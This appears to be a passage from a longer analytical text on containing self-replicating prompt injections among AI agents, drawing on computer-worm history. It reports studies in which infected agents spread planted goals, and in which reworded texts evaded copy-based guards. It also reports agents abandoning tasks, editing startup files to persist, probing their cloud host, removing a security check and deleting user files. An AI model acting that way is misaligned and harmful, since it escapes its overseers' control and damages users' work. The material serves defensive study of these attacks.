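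The 20-minute limit follows from the epidemic equation. With these numbers, β is 10 × 360,000 / 2³², or 0.00084 per second, so an infected machine finds a new victim about every 20 minutes. If the system blacklists each machine sooner than that, R is below 1. The limit for the real Code Red was about 33 minutes, because it spread more slowly than the simulated worm. With filtering, the worm spreads freely until the filter starts and then stops everywhere, so the outcome depends only on how many machines it has reached by then, not on how quickly each one is caught.

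Faster worms leave much less time to respond. Just to keep infections below 10 percent at 100 attempts per second, blacklisting had to start within three minutes and filtering within 18. At 1,000 attempts per second, filtering had to start within two minutes. Slammer made four times as many attempts per second but had only about a fifth as many machines to find, so it would have left roughly as little time. People can't respond that quickly, so containment has to be automatic.

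Moore and colleagues then modeled what happens when only some networks take part, using a map of the Internet from the day of the Code Red outbreak. With a two-hour reaction time, filters around the customers of three quarters of all networks let the worm reach more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. Filters at just the 40 largest networks kept infections below 5 percent of vulnerable machines, because nearly all traffic passes through those networks.

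Containment systems on the 100 largest networks could not stop a worm that made 100 infection attempts per second. The systems covered about 99 percent of the paths between vulnerable machines, but the worm still infected at least 18 percent of those machines within a day, however fast the systems reacted. It could spread through the remaining 1 percent of paths about as fast as a worm making one attempt per second on an unprotected network. Similarly, a company that screens every message between its agents but overlooks a shared folder leaves a path through which an infection can spread.

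### Quarantine on suspicion

A system that must react to an unknown worm within seconds can only look for unusual behavior, which healthy machines sometimes show. Zou and colleagues therefore proposed quarantining every suspicious machine at once and releasing it after a short, fixed time, even if nobody has inspected it. They compare this to the quarantines during the SARS outbreak, when people with even slight symptoms were isolated until the risk had passed.

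Let λ₁ (lambda) be the rate at which the detector catches an infected machine that is free to spread the worm, and T the length of a quarantine. The machine is free for 1/λ₁ on average and then confined for T, so the share of its time that it spends in quarantine is

p₁ = λ₁T / (1 + λ₁T)

The same formula, with the false-alarm rate λ₂ in place of λ₁, gives the share p₂ for healthy machines. The worm can spread only if both machines are free, so β falls to

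β(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

In an example based on Slammer, the detector catches an infected machine after five seconds on average and quarantines it for ten. It raises two false alarms a day for each healthy machine. Infected machines then spend two thirds of their time in quarantine, so the worm spreads a third as fast, while a healthy machine spends only 20 seconds a day there.

Without any cleaning, the worm still infects every machine eventually, because the system releases infected machines from quarantine. If the system held each machine until staff cleaned it, an infected machine would have only about five seconds to spread the worm and would infect 0.35 others on average (R = 0.35). But with 75,000 machines, staff would also have to inspect 150,000 false alarms a day. A compromise is to clean only some machines during quarantine. By the same arithmetic, R falls below 1 if staff clean infected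 machines in more than 35 percent of their quarantines.

That target is easier to reach with agents, because software can clean an agent during the pause by restoring its context and memory from a copy saved before the suspicious text arrived. If the alarm was false, the agent loses the work it did after the copy was saved. The restored agent is still susceptible to infection.

### Fingerprints made automatically

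Content filtering can only be as fast as the search for a worm's signature, which people at first did by hand. *Automated Worm Fingerprinting* (Singh, Estan and colleagues, 2004) introduced EarlyBird, a system that automates the search. EarlyBird flags strings of bytes that recur in network traffic and travel from many senders to many receivers. Requiring many senders rules out popular web pages, which also recur but come from one server. Over months of use at the University of California, San Diego, EarlyBird found every worm and virus known to be active on the network, as well as several unknown at the time.

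A polymorphic worm, which changes its content from copy to copy, can defeat a search for one unbroken string. *On the Convergence Rates of Learning-based Signature Generation Schemes* (2019) describes how a later system, Polygraph, combined several separate strings into one signature, since even a disguised worm usually has to keep the pieces that trigger the flaw. In the extreme case that Moore and colleagues describe, every infected machine sends a different version that needs its own signature, so filtering is no better than blacklisting.

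Harmful text that agents reword at every step comes close to this extreme. Defenders then can't rely on one filter to stop all the infected agents, so they have to catch each one before it infects another, as with the 20-minute limit for blacklisting.

Fingerprinting can flag the wrong text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined 2,000 documents from Poison Fountain, a tool that generates web text with planted errors for AI systems to pick up. Every error the researchers confirmed by hand appeared only once. The strings that recurred were harmless material from the tool's sources, such as license text and real names, so a filter based on repetition would have blocked that material and let the errors through.

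### Looking for copied text

The best-known detector for self-replicating prompt injections also looks for repetition, but within a single agent's work. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built an early worm of this kind, Morris II, and tested it in a laboratory on email assistants. The assistants looked up old emails for context whenever they wrote a reply, so one infected email in the archive could affect many replies.

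The researchers' guard, the Virtual Donkey, compares each reply with the emails the assistant has just read. A reply that repeats a long passage from one of them may be carrying the worm. The guard uses three standard measures of word overlap and passes the highest score on each to a small statistical classifier. If the classifier flags the reply as a possible worm, the guard warns the user, who decides whether to send it. The guard doesn't need a second language model, and a later version of *Here Comes the AI Worm* reports that it added no more than 38 milliseconds.

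In a test with equal numbers of infected and clean replies, the guard caught all the infected ones and wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the clean ones. It did nearly as well on attack texts it had not seen in training, but less well on a different email archive. Cohen and colleagues did not test it against attackers who adapt their text to avoid it, and they warn that such attacks might succeed.

In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) tested the guard's public version on variations of a harmless planted instruction to add seven to the ticket number in the incoming email and pass the procedure on. Xiao ran each of 72 versions, most of them reworded or rearranged, through a chain of three agents. A version counted as spreading if the second and third agents both added seven to their own new ticket numbers, which they could not do by copying an earlier answer.

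With GPT-6 Luna, 19 versions spread and the guard missed eight of them; with GPT-6.1 Sol, none spread. The guard also flagged 70 of Luna's 192 legitimate replies, including all 30 in which Luna had correctly quoted a passage or reused a template at the user's request. Xiao then raised the threshold until there were no false alarms on one set of replies. At that setting, the guard caught one of the 19 and still flagged 15 of 192 legitimate replies in a new set. Half of the legitimate tasks involved copying, so the false-alarm rate would be lower in ordinary email. But agents that work together often have to quote a document, fill in a form or pass on a piece of code, which are the kinds of tasks the guard most often wrongly flags.

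### Checking what an agent saves

Rewording helps a harmful instruction get past a guard that looks for copied text, but the instruction must still reach the agent's memory to outlast the session. *Share-Borne AI Virus* ran its assistants in OpenClaw, which saves memories without checking them. The researchers therefore tried a general-purpose classifier as a check, asking it one yes-or-no question about each agent's list of memories.

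The first question was essentially whether the list contained instructions aimed at the agent. The classifier flagged all 104 infected lists and none of the 104 ordinary ones. It caught all 12 lists in which another language model had reworded the harmful instructions. But it also flagged all 24 harmless lists that contained instructions, such as a user's request to always confirm the total before ordering.

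The researchers then asked whether the instructions seemed to come from someone other than the user. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that the classifier still caught every infected list from the main attack, while false alarms fell from 24 to 4. The remaining mistakes involved routines for handling data, such as archiving chat logs every week, which resemble instructions to leak data.

All 104 infected lists came from one attack text, which nobody had designed to avoid the classifier. The check is also much weaker against lists that contain a false belief but no instruction. With the first question, the classifier missed four of five such lists. An agent could therefore keep a harmful goal even after the check has blocked the instruction to pass it on.

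### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if infections are rare. Let π (pi) be the share of items that are infected, s the share of infected items the detector flags, and f the share of harmless items it flags. The chance that an alarm is right is then

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a company's agents update 10,000 memory lists in a day, and ten of the lists are infected. The memory check flags all ten. If 5 percent of the harmless lists contain instructions, the check also wrongly flags one in six of those roughly 500 lists, or about 83. Staff receive about 93 alarms, of which 11 percent are real. The table shows how the share of real alarms changes with the infection rate for both detectors, assuming they miss no infections.

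| Share of items infected | Alarms that are right: email guard | Alarms that are right: memory check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.7% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 11% |
| 1% | 40% | 55% |
| 20% | 94% | 97% |
| 50% | 99% | 99% |

The 5 percent is a guess, and the share of alarms that are right depends heavily on it. Coding agents, for example, may save mostly instructions. If every harmless list contained instructions, only 0.6 percent of alarms would be right at an infection rate of 0.1 percent. The rate of one in six is also uncertain, because it comes from 24 lists.

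The table also suggests that the response should become stricter as an outbreak grows. When infections are rare, an alarm justifies little more than a short pause and an automatic check. Once staff have confirmed several infections, a new alarm is much more likely to be real, and longer quarantines make sense. Zou and colleagues similarly recommend making the detector more sensitive and quarantines longer as a worm becomes more dangerous.

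### Useful ideas spread too

A version of EarlyBird for agents would look for passages or ideas that spread from many writers to many readers. A harmful goal can spread this way, but so can a corrected price, a new company template or a fix for a broken tool. A warning about an attack would also spread quickly, and might quote the attack. If agents pass on what helps them with their work, the most useful ideas will have the highest R, so wide repetition doesn't show that something is harmful.

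Repeated content was better evidence of a worm, because ordinary programs seldom send the same bytes from many machines to many others. File-sharing networks are an exception, since many users send one another the same popular file.

Sometimes even the full text of an exchange doesn't show whether it is harmful. Xiao constructed 64 pairs of cases in which the request, the stored contact details and the reply were identical, but a separate policy allowed the reply in one case and forbade it in the other. A detector given only the text must give the same answer to both, so it gets half of the cases wrong. Adding the policy to its input makes it possible to get them all right. An automatic quarantine for agents therefore needs information about what the user and the company have authorized.

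Defenders can still use repetition to choose what to test. They could give a widely copied passage to a few clean test agents without access to real tools, and see whether the agents try anything their task doesn't call for. Xiao's ticket-number experiment is a simple version of this test. Testing every message this way would be too slow and expensive, but a few documents often account for much of the spread. In the large groups of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the three assistants that infected the most others were each the most widely read in their run.

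### What to isolate

Resetting an infected agent does not end an outbreak if the agent can pick up the behavior again from a document still in circulation. Waiting doesn't help either, since assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* showed no measurable tendency to forget the planted goal over 15 time steps.

A quarantine has to cover the agent, its memory, and everything it has written since it was infected. Defenders also need to find the document that the agent picked up the behavior from, and the other agents that have read any of these documents. This contact tracing requires a log of which agent read and wrote which version of each file. Moving suspicious documents to a place that agents can't read is safer than deleting them, since staff can study them and restore any that turn out to be harmless.

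The simulations give a rough idea of how quickly quarantine has to happen. Half of all transmissions took place within 10 steps of the infecting assistant's own infection, and three quarters within 16. Isolating each assistant and all its documents 10 steps after infection would have prevented about half of its transmissions, cutting the early R from 1.66 to about 0.83. Isolating them after 16 steps would have cut it only to about 1.25. The deadline for getting R below 1 therefore lies somewhere between 10 and 16 steps, but these are turns in a simulated schedule, and nobody knows how they would translate into hours in a real office.

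Isolating only the assistant would work less well, because its documents would keep infecting readers, typically three steps after it wrote them but sometimes much later.

Quarantine needs to block connections to outside services first, because cleanup cannot retrieve copies of documents that have already been sent. Depending on the model, 96 to 100 percent of infected assistants sent at least one document to the attacker's server.

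When a fresh agent takes over a quarantined agent's work, it is safer to start it from the user's original request, or from a record saved before the infection, even if this means repeating some work. Giving it the quarantined agent's session record is riskier because RogueHandoff-20 showed that agents often carry out a forbidden action they inherit this way.

### Who may isolate it

In 2010, Scott Charney of Microsoft proposed a quarantine in which Internet service providers would cut infected computers off from the whole Internet, clean and update them, and then reconnect them. The security writer Bruce Schneier replied in *Internet Quarantines*, on his blog Schneier on Security, that public health was the right way to look at the problem, but that a quarantine works only if the infection is easy to recognize, the separation holds, only a small part of the population needs isolating, and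 the benefits outweigh the costs.

For agents, recognition is the hardest condition to meet, because harmful behavior can look like ordinary work. Separation requires knowing every path by which an infected agent can reach others. The third condition makes an early response essential, because once an attack has reached most of a group, as it did in the large simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, isolating every infected agent would stop most of the work. The harm from isolation also depends on what the agent does. Pausing one that summarizes reports does little harm, but pausing one that monitors patients could be dangerous. Schneier had the same worry about people whose telephone or medical device needed the Internet.

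Schneier's larger concern was who would decide which computers to quarantine. On a company or university network, the owner decides, but the Internet has no owner. Charney's plan would have needed a central authority to define how infected a computer must be before a provider cuts it off, and a way to appeal. Schneier also expected companies to want the system for other purposes, with Microsoft using it against unlicensed copies of its software and the music and film industries using it against piracy.

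A reader commenting on Schneier on Security pointed out that Qwest, an American service provider, had been quarantining customers' machines based on their behavior since 2006. Another complained that Qwest gave customers no evidence of an infection and required them to install a particular company's antivirus program.

A company that runs its own agents, like a network owner, can pause any of them. When documents pass between companies or between people's personal assistants, no one has authority over both sides. A forum can remove posts, but it can't clean the agents that have already read them. The company that provides the model could stop agents belonging to many customers at once, so it is the closest equivalent to Charney's service providers. But to detect behavior that has been reworded, it would have to read what those agents read and write, including private memories.

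The risk of misuse is also greater with agents than it was with computers, because deciding whether to quarantine an agent means judging what it is trying to do. The goals planted in *Share-Borne AI Virus* ranged from a preference for Coca-Cola to repeatedly running an attacker's software. Few people would object to quarantining an agent for running the attacker's software, but a provider that could also quarantine agents for preferring Coca-Cola would have power over which products they recommend, and perhaps over which opinions they pass on.

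Another reader of Schneier's essay warned that attackers could do damage by taking control of the quarantine mechanism. With agents, attackers may not need that control, because text that triggers the detector could be enough to get healthy agents shut down. Short automatic holds limit the harm from both attacks and mistakes. Longer holds need a named person who can review the evidence and release the agent, and that person should not work for a company that gains from keeping it offline.

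## Patching and immunization: making machines and agents resistant

A machine that leaves quarantine clean but unrepaired can catch the same worm again within minutes. Immunization removes the weakness that let the worm in. For computers, this usually means a patch, a correction to faulty software that the vendor distributes and each owner installs. For agents, it can mean training the model further or just adding a warning to the agent's instructions.

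### Why available patches failed

Microsoft had released a patch before each of these four worms broke out.

| Worm | Patch released | Outbreak | Time to install it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 18 June 2001 | 19 July 2001 | 31 days |
| Slammer | 24 July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | 185 days |
| Blaster | 16 July 2003 | 11 August 2003 | 26 days |
| WannaCry | 14 March 2017 | 12 May 2017 | 59 days |

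A patch protects only the machines whose owners install it, and owners have reasons to wait. Patching a busy server often means restarting it, and the new version may break other programs, so careful administrators test it first. Some of Slammer's victims didn't know they had the vulnerable software, because other companies had built a version of Microsoft's database into their products. A patch also helps attackers, who can compare the corrected program with the old one to find the flaw.

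In *Security Holes... Who Cares?* (2003), Eric Rescorla measured how long administrators took to patch a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program. Two weeks after the flaw was announced, more than two thirds of the servers in the study were still vulnerable. A second wave of patching came only after a worm began exploiting the flaw.

WannaCry encrypted the files on each machine it infected and demanded payment to restore them. It relied on an attack tool developed by the US National Security Agency and published by a group of hackers a month earlier. The worm infected more than 200,000 machines in some 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that it disrupted at least 81 of the 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England, although the service's technology body had sent alerts in March and April telling them to patch. Most of the infected NHS machines ran Windows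 7, for which a patch was already available. The outbreak slowed when the security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered a web address that the worm looked up before doing anything else, because new copies shut down if the address answered.

### How many have to be immune

Not every machine needs the patch for an outbreak to fail. Suppose each infected machine would infect R others in a fully susceptible population, and a share v of the population is immune. A share v of those infections then fails, which leaves R(1 − v). The outbreak dies out if this is below 1, so the immune share has to satisfy

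v > 1 − 1/R

If the protection stops only a fraction e of infections, each protected member counts for less, and the condition becomes

v > (1 − 1/R)/e

The table applies both formulas to three of the reproduction numbers for agents from earlier sections.

| R | Where it comes from | Share to protect, if protection is complete | Share to protect, if it stops 80% of infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | GPT-5.6 Luna assistants sharing files | 23% | 29% |
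| 2.1 | Kimi-K2.6 assistants sharing files | 52% | 65% |
| 21 | Kimi-K2.5 in *AgentWorm*'s projection | 95% | Impossible |

In a group of 30 Luna assistants, seven immune ones would be enough. With an R of 21, protecting every agent fails unless the protection stops at least 95 percent of infections. (*AgentWorm*'s own growth formula gives a slightly stricter 97 percent.)

Fast worms were closer to the last row. If a machine infected with Slammer stayed online for an hour, its β of 4.9 per minute gives an R of about 295. To prevent the outbreak, owners would have had to patch 99.7 percent of the 75,000 vulnerable machines, leaving about 250. Patching fewer would still have slowed the worm and reduced the damage.

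### Protecting the best-connected first

The threshold assumes that defenders choose whom to immunize at random. They can do much better if some members have far more contacts than others, because a well-connected member is both more likely to catch an infection and able to pass it to more others. For an infection that travels along fixed links, and passes along each one with probability T,

R = T × Σk(k − 1) / Σk

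where k is the number of links a member has and the sums run over the whole population. An infection that follows a random link reaches a member with k links in proportion to k, and can leave by any of the other k − 1.

In a hypothetical network of 100 agents, 90 have four links each and ten coordinators have 24 each. If the chance of transmission across a link (T) is 0.2, each infected agent initially infects an average of 2.2 others (R). Immunizing ten agents at random lowers R to about 2.0, whereas immunizing the ten coordinators lowers it to 0.36. Random immunization would have to cover 55 percent of the agents to bring R down to the threshold of 1.

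This did little against worms like Code Red and Slammer, which could reach any machine by guessing its address, so there were no hubs to protect. Agents that share files do have hubs, such as the widely read assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, and an operator can identify them from access logs. Without logs, a method that physicists Reuven Cohen, Shlomo Havlin and Daniel ben-Avraham proposed in 2003 may help. The operator picks agents at random and immunizes one contact of each, since a random agent's contact tends to have more links than the agent itself.

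### Alerts a machine can check, and a worm that carried a patch

Patching by hand could never have kept up with Slammer, so researchers looked for ways to immunize machines during an outbreak. Vigilante, which Manuel Costa and colleagues presented in 2005, did this without requiring machines to trust one another. (Costa later worked on FIDES, the system that labels untrusted data inside an agent.)

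A few machines ran closely monitored versions of common software. When one of them detected that data from the network was about to take control of a program, it broadcast an alert containing the messages responsible. Each recipient replayed those messages against its own copy of the software in an isolated environment and accepted the alert only if they took control there too, so a false alert wasted only a moment of computing time. From the replay, the recipient also worked out which features a message needed to exploit the flaw, and blocked every message that had them. This stopped many disguised versions of the worm as well as the original.

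Welchia, a worm released a week after Blaster in August 2003, patched computers without getting their owners' agreement or giving them a chance to test the patch. It entered through the same flaw as Blaster, deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer. But it searched for machines to repair so aggressively that its traffic overloaded networks, including the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps and Air Canada's check-in system.

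### A paragraph that protects agents

The easiest way to immunize agents is to warn them. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested a warning in *Mind Viruses*, their study of what makes agents adopt self-spreading ideas. The experiments used teams of coding agents and long chains of agents that met in pairs.

Each coding team had six agents. One started with the idea in its instructions and could only send messages, while the other five had programming tasks. After 30 turns, a language model graded each agent's memory file, and the researchers counted an agent as infected only if its file clearly promoted the idea.

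The harmless ideas, concern for whales and for AI welfare, spread more easily than the harmful ones. The idea that AI should dominate people took hold among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Spread also depended on the team's layout. When the first agent could write to only one teammate, who then had to convince the rest, most infections stopped at that teammate.

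Some infected Gemini agents abandoned their work and changed startup files so that the message would persist. They often discussed how to convert or shut out teammates who had not joined. More serious actions were rare. In one of 20 runs, agents probed the cloud service that hosted their computer.

In the chains, two agents talked for up to ten turns each, and then the software erased their contexts. Any agent whose files still contained the idea then talked with new partners. Over as many as ten steps, the content of an idea often faded while agents kept passing something on. One text about American dominance became a concern for the type of computer the agents ran on. An idea can therefore keep spreading after losing its harmful content, and an outbreak can continue after a monitor looking for the original idea stops detecting it.

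Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested four texts that asked for a specific action, from leaving a cryptocurrency advertisement in a file to deleting a user's files. All four spread through Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and their rates of spread stayed nearly constant after a small drop at the second step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers wrote the text into its identity file, it removed the text and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant. But GPT-5.4, which had rejected AI supremacy in the coding teams, was about as susceptible to the action texts as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Evidently, resistance to one harmful text doesn't reliably predict resistance to another, and more capable models aren't always safer.

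Agents with no task and no defined role were the easiest to infect. Having a task helped mainly by distracting infected agents, which worked on their project files and didn't raise the subject. A vivid personality did not reliably help. One agent playing a pirate stayed in character but installed everything its partner recommended.

The warning was a single paragraph in the agent's identity file about patterns of thought that promote their own spread. It reduced infections in the chains to almost none, and it still worked when the researchers searched for new texts to defeat it. In many conversations, the warned agent persuaded its infected partner to clean its own file. The warning therefore lowered the chance of infection per contact and shortened the partner's infectious period.

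An operator who warns agents about an idea before resetting the infected ones can reset them in any order, which makes cleanup much easier. Without the warning, once the idea has infected a large part of the population, the operator has to reset most of the infected agents at once, because any that remain can reinfect the others.

It is less clear how far the result extends. The warning describes ideas that include a request to spread them, but the unfinished work in RogueHandoff-20 included no such request, and neither did the number conversations in Weckbecker and colleagues' experiment. The agents also had short conversations and nearly empty files, so a warning might have less effect after weeks of accumulated notes. And an agent that can edit its identity file can delete the warning, so the operator should put it in instructions that the agent can't change.

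### Training models against text that copies itself

Developers can also build resistance into the model. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that the company trained against a varied group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when it got a defender to follow a planted instruction, and the defenders earned rewards for resisting and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger attacks. By the end of training, it could break nearly all of OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5.

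OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. The success rate of one class of attack was more than 95 percent against GPT-5.1 and later fell to less than 10 percent. The company found no loss of ordinary abilities, so the model wasn't safer merely because it refused more work.

In June 2026, during this work, OpenAI gave the attacker the extra goal of making the target repeat the injection somewhere others could read it. The attacker succeeded, and OpenAI published the result on 25 September as "Self-replicating prompt injections exist". *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes examples involving emails, files and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. In one, an agent removed a security check from a software project. All the examples were simulated,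 and each showed one agent making a copy but did not show that copy infecting a second agent.

OpenAI said it published because the type of attack was new, not because of any real incident, according to IT之家's *从沙箱逃逸到AI“蠕虫”，OpenAI上线新站披露多起智能体失控事件* (2026). Morris II did much the same to email assistants in 2024. OpenAI's result also shows that an automated attacker can find such texts for much newer models when given that goal.

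The company now includes self-reproduction among GPT-Red's goals, so that future models will encounter such texts in training. It expects this to make them more resistant. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) raises the possibility that the training will instead teach models to carry out the attacks more covertly.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* offers some outside evidence on how well such training works. GPT-5.6 Luna, the most resistant of its four models, belongs to the family that OpenAI had trained against GPT-Red. The researchers needed far more test runs to find a text that spread among Luna assistants than one that spread among GPT-OSS-120B assistants, but once they had one, R still rose above 1. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the training, since the models differ in other ways, but it suggests that a model can be hard to attack and still sustain an outbreak.

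OpenAI's newer figures show a similar gap between kinds of attack. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 percent of direct injections but 97.13 percent of indirect ones, which reach a model through outside material such as emails and web pages. Harmful text from another agent usually arrives that way. If each exposure had a 2.87 percent chance of infecting an agent, R would stay below 1 as long as each infected agent exposed fewer than 35 others.

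But an average failure rate of 2.87 percent could mean that every text works about one time in 35, or that one text in 35 works every time. The second case is much worse, because agents copy the self-replicating texts that work. To judge the risk of an outbreak, a developer needs to know how often the most effective texts succeed and how often agents that read them pass them on.

### The cost of suspicion

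Agents that distrust one another are harder to infect but may also cooperate less well. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, using a team of agents that ran a simulated chemical facility. An attacker controlled one agent and used it to send harmful instructions that other agents passed along.

The researchers tried four defenses. Two gave the agents general safety instructions. The other two, which they called vaccines, planted false memories of having received a malicious request and handled it safely. The defenses reduced both the spread of harmful instructions and how often agents carried them out. They also tended to make agents less willing to cooperate with legitimate but unusual requests.

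Even rare wrong refusals add up in a team. If each agent wrongly refuses 2 percent of requests, a job that needs 20 handoffs has only a 67 percent chance of getting through without a wrong refusal. In *Mind Viruses*, one agent cured by a warned partner left itself a note to "prefer skepticism over efficiency". That is good advice for an agent meeting strangers, but it could delay a lot of legitimate work among teammates who exchange hundreds of messages a day.

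Training need not have the same drawback, since GPT-Red's defenders earned their reward only if they also finished the task. But those tasks had one clear user and one attacker. In a team, an agent often has to decide whether an odd request from a colleague is an attack or part of a plan it hasn't heard about.

### A cure that spreads by itself

Cowpox, named after the mild disease that protected people against smallpox, is a defense against *Agent Smith*, an attack that Gu and colleagues demonstrated in 2024 in simulated populations of up to a million image-reading agents. The models are now outdated, but the attack is a clear example of an epidemic that spread through the agents' memories.

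Each agent in those simulations kept an album of images. In every round the agents formed random pairs, and one agent in each pair picked an image from its album and asked the other about it. The attacker planted an altered image that agents picked far more often than any other and that made them produce harmful output. With r for the infected share, the spread follows

dr/dt = βr(1 − r)/2 − γr

where β is the chance that an infected questioner infects its partner and γ the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round. The division by two reflects the fact that only half the agents ask questions in each round. R is therefore β/(2γ). If it is above 1, the infected share settles at 1 − 2γ/β.

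*Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the defender controls only a few of the agents. When one of these agents receives the altered image, a language model flags the suspicious output, and the agent creates a harmless image that other agents will choose over the altered one. It then shares this cure in ordinary conversation. The cure displaces the attack in infected agents and temporarily protects healthy ones, which also pass it on.

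Whether the cure wins depends on what happens when a cured agent meets an infected one. Let ε (epsilon) be the chance that the cured agent converts the infected one if it asks the question, and η (eta) the chance of the reverse if the infected agent asks. Each is equally likely to ask, so the cure gains ground on average if

ε > η

The researchers prove that under this condition the infection eventually disappears, although their proof assumes that infected agents never recover on their own. An agent also loses its protection when it deletes the cure from its album, which held only ten images in most of their tests.

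Cowpox avoids Welchia's worst fault, extra traffic, because the cure travels in conversations that would have taken place anyway. But it still changes the memory of agents whose owners haven't agreed to it, and a mistake in the cure would spread as widely as the cure itself. The method also depends on a program that selects images by a numerical score, so the defender can calculate which image it will choose. With agents that exchange text, the cure would have to be a more persuasive message, and nobody can calculate in advance which of two messages another agent will find more persuasive.

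### When a warning looks like an attack

A warning that includes instructions to save it and pass it on has the same form as a self-replicating prompt injection. An agent given the warning from *Mind Viruses* might well reject such a text, and would often be right to, because an attacker could easily present a harmful text as a security notice. But agents that accept warnings from anyone are vulnerable to any instructions in a false one.

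Vigilante solved this problem for computers by letting each machine test an alert, and a version of that test could work for agents. An alert would include the suspicious text, and the recipient's software would try it on several isolated copies of the agent. If any copy started to act on the text or tried to pass it on, the software would confirm the alert. Five copies would catch a text with a 40 percent success rate about 92 percent of the time. Catching a text with a 10 percent success rate about 90 percent of the time would take 22 copies. This is slower and less certain than replaying a worm, and a text that works only in a particular situation may do nothing in the test. The test also wouldn't produce a filter like Vigilante's, because a text that agents restate in new words has no fixed features to block.

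A simpler solution is for the operator to write the warning, put it in every agent's instructions and tell the agents to ignore warnings from anyone else. This works inside a company. Agents belonging to different owners would need a source of warnings that all the owners trust, much as computer users relied on antivirus companies.

### Updating every copy at once

In one respect, AI companies are far better placed than Microsoft was in 2003. Most people use the leading models through the provider's servers, so the provider can replace a model there and every new session will run the improved version, whether or not the customer does anything. A software vendor had to persuade millions of owners to act. (If all agents run the same model, a single update covers them all, which is one argument for uniformity.)

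Some of the delays that slowed software patching also apply to AI models. Many businesses ask for a model version that won't change because a new one may disrupt a system that works, which is also why administrators postponed patches. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights must replace their own copy. Training also takes time, so an operator facing an outbreak would probably add a warning within minutes and wait months for a better model.

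A larger difference is that an update changes the model but leaves the agents' memories and documents as they were. Willison's *AI Worming through Word* (2026) describes an attack that the researcher Håkon Måløy found on Copilot in Microsoft Word. Documents written with Copilot's help could carry the attack's hidden instructions and spread them further, even after the original document was gone. A patched computer is safe from old copies of a worm, but an updated agent reads the harmful text again each time it loads an infected memory.

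Imperfect resistance becomes riskier when an agent rereads the same harmful note every session. If the agent has a 2.87 percent chance of acting on the note at each reading, and the readings are independent, it would act on the note within 24 sessions about half the time and within 100 sessions about 95 percent of the time. When operators update a model, they should therefore also use isolated copies of the new model to search stored memories and files for harmful notes.

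Developers don't expect agents to become completely resistant. In December 2025, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and wrote that it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). Tests with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defense and keeps adjusting, support this view. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper that Simon Willison discussed on his blog, found that such attacks got past most of the published defenses it examined, many of which had seemed almost perfect in their developers' own tests. The warning in *Mind Viruses* withstood an adaptive search, but Papadopoulos and colleagues say they didn't optimize their search method and call for more thorough attacks on the warning.

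OpenAI therefore also limits the damage an agent can do once an attacker has misled it. It compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can hand out refunds and gift cards. Some customers will mislead even a well-trained worker, so the company caps what the worker can give away. OpenAI's plan after a security incident in July 2026 likewise combines work on model alignment with containment, monitoring and incident response.

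## The software monoculture debate and populations of one model

When every agent runs the same model, its provider can repair them all with one update, but a text that misleads one agent may mislead the rest. Security experts debated a similar tradeoff in the 2000s, when nearly every personal computer ran Microsoft Windows. Critics called this a monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop.

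The idea of protecting computers by making them different is older than the monoculture debate. In *Building diverse computer systems*, Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) pointed out that diversity makes living populations robust, while computers are remarkably alike. They proposed making random changes to each copy of a program while preserving its specified behavior, so people could keep using the same programs. Attacks often depend on details outside the specification, such as where in memory a program stores a certain value, so an attack written for one copy would fail on others.

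### The argument of "CyberInsecurity"

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, used the biological comparison against Microsoft's dominance. The seven authors were security experts, and their publisher was a trade group that had opposed Microsoft during its antitrust case. The argument has five premises:

1. Advanced societies can't function without networked computers.
2. Nearly all those computers share the same flaws. Windows made up 94 percent of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002.
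3. An attack threatens a whole society only if it hits something irreplaceable, such as air traffic control, or cascades from machine to machine. Experts can guard a few irreplaceable systems, but cascades spread among ordinary users' computers, which no expert looks after.
4. Spare machines protect against random breakdowns but not against cascades, because an attack that works on one machine also works on its spares. Only different kinds of machine limit the damage.
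5. Users won't diversify by themselves. They need to exchange files with people who use Microsoft Office, and Microsoft ties its programs so closely together that replacing one is difficult.

Geer and colleagues concluded that governments had to intervene. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a critical industry or in government, and that Microsoft should have to offer Office on rival systems or publish the technical details that competitors needed.

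They also estimated that Windows had 15 to 35 times as many flaws as its competitors. That figure is weak because it is based on estimates that Microsoft's systems had four to six times as much code, and on a rule of thumb that complexity grows with the square of code size, rather than on a count of flaws. But the case for diversity doesn't depend on that figure, since a worm can spread through a single flaw if enough machines have it.

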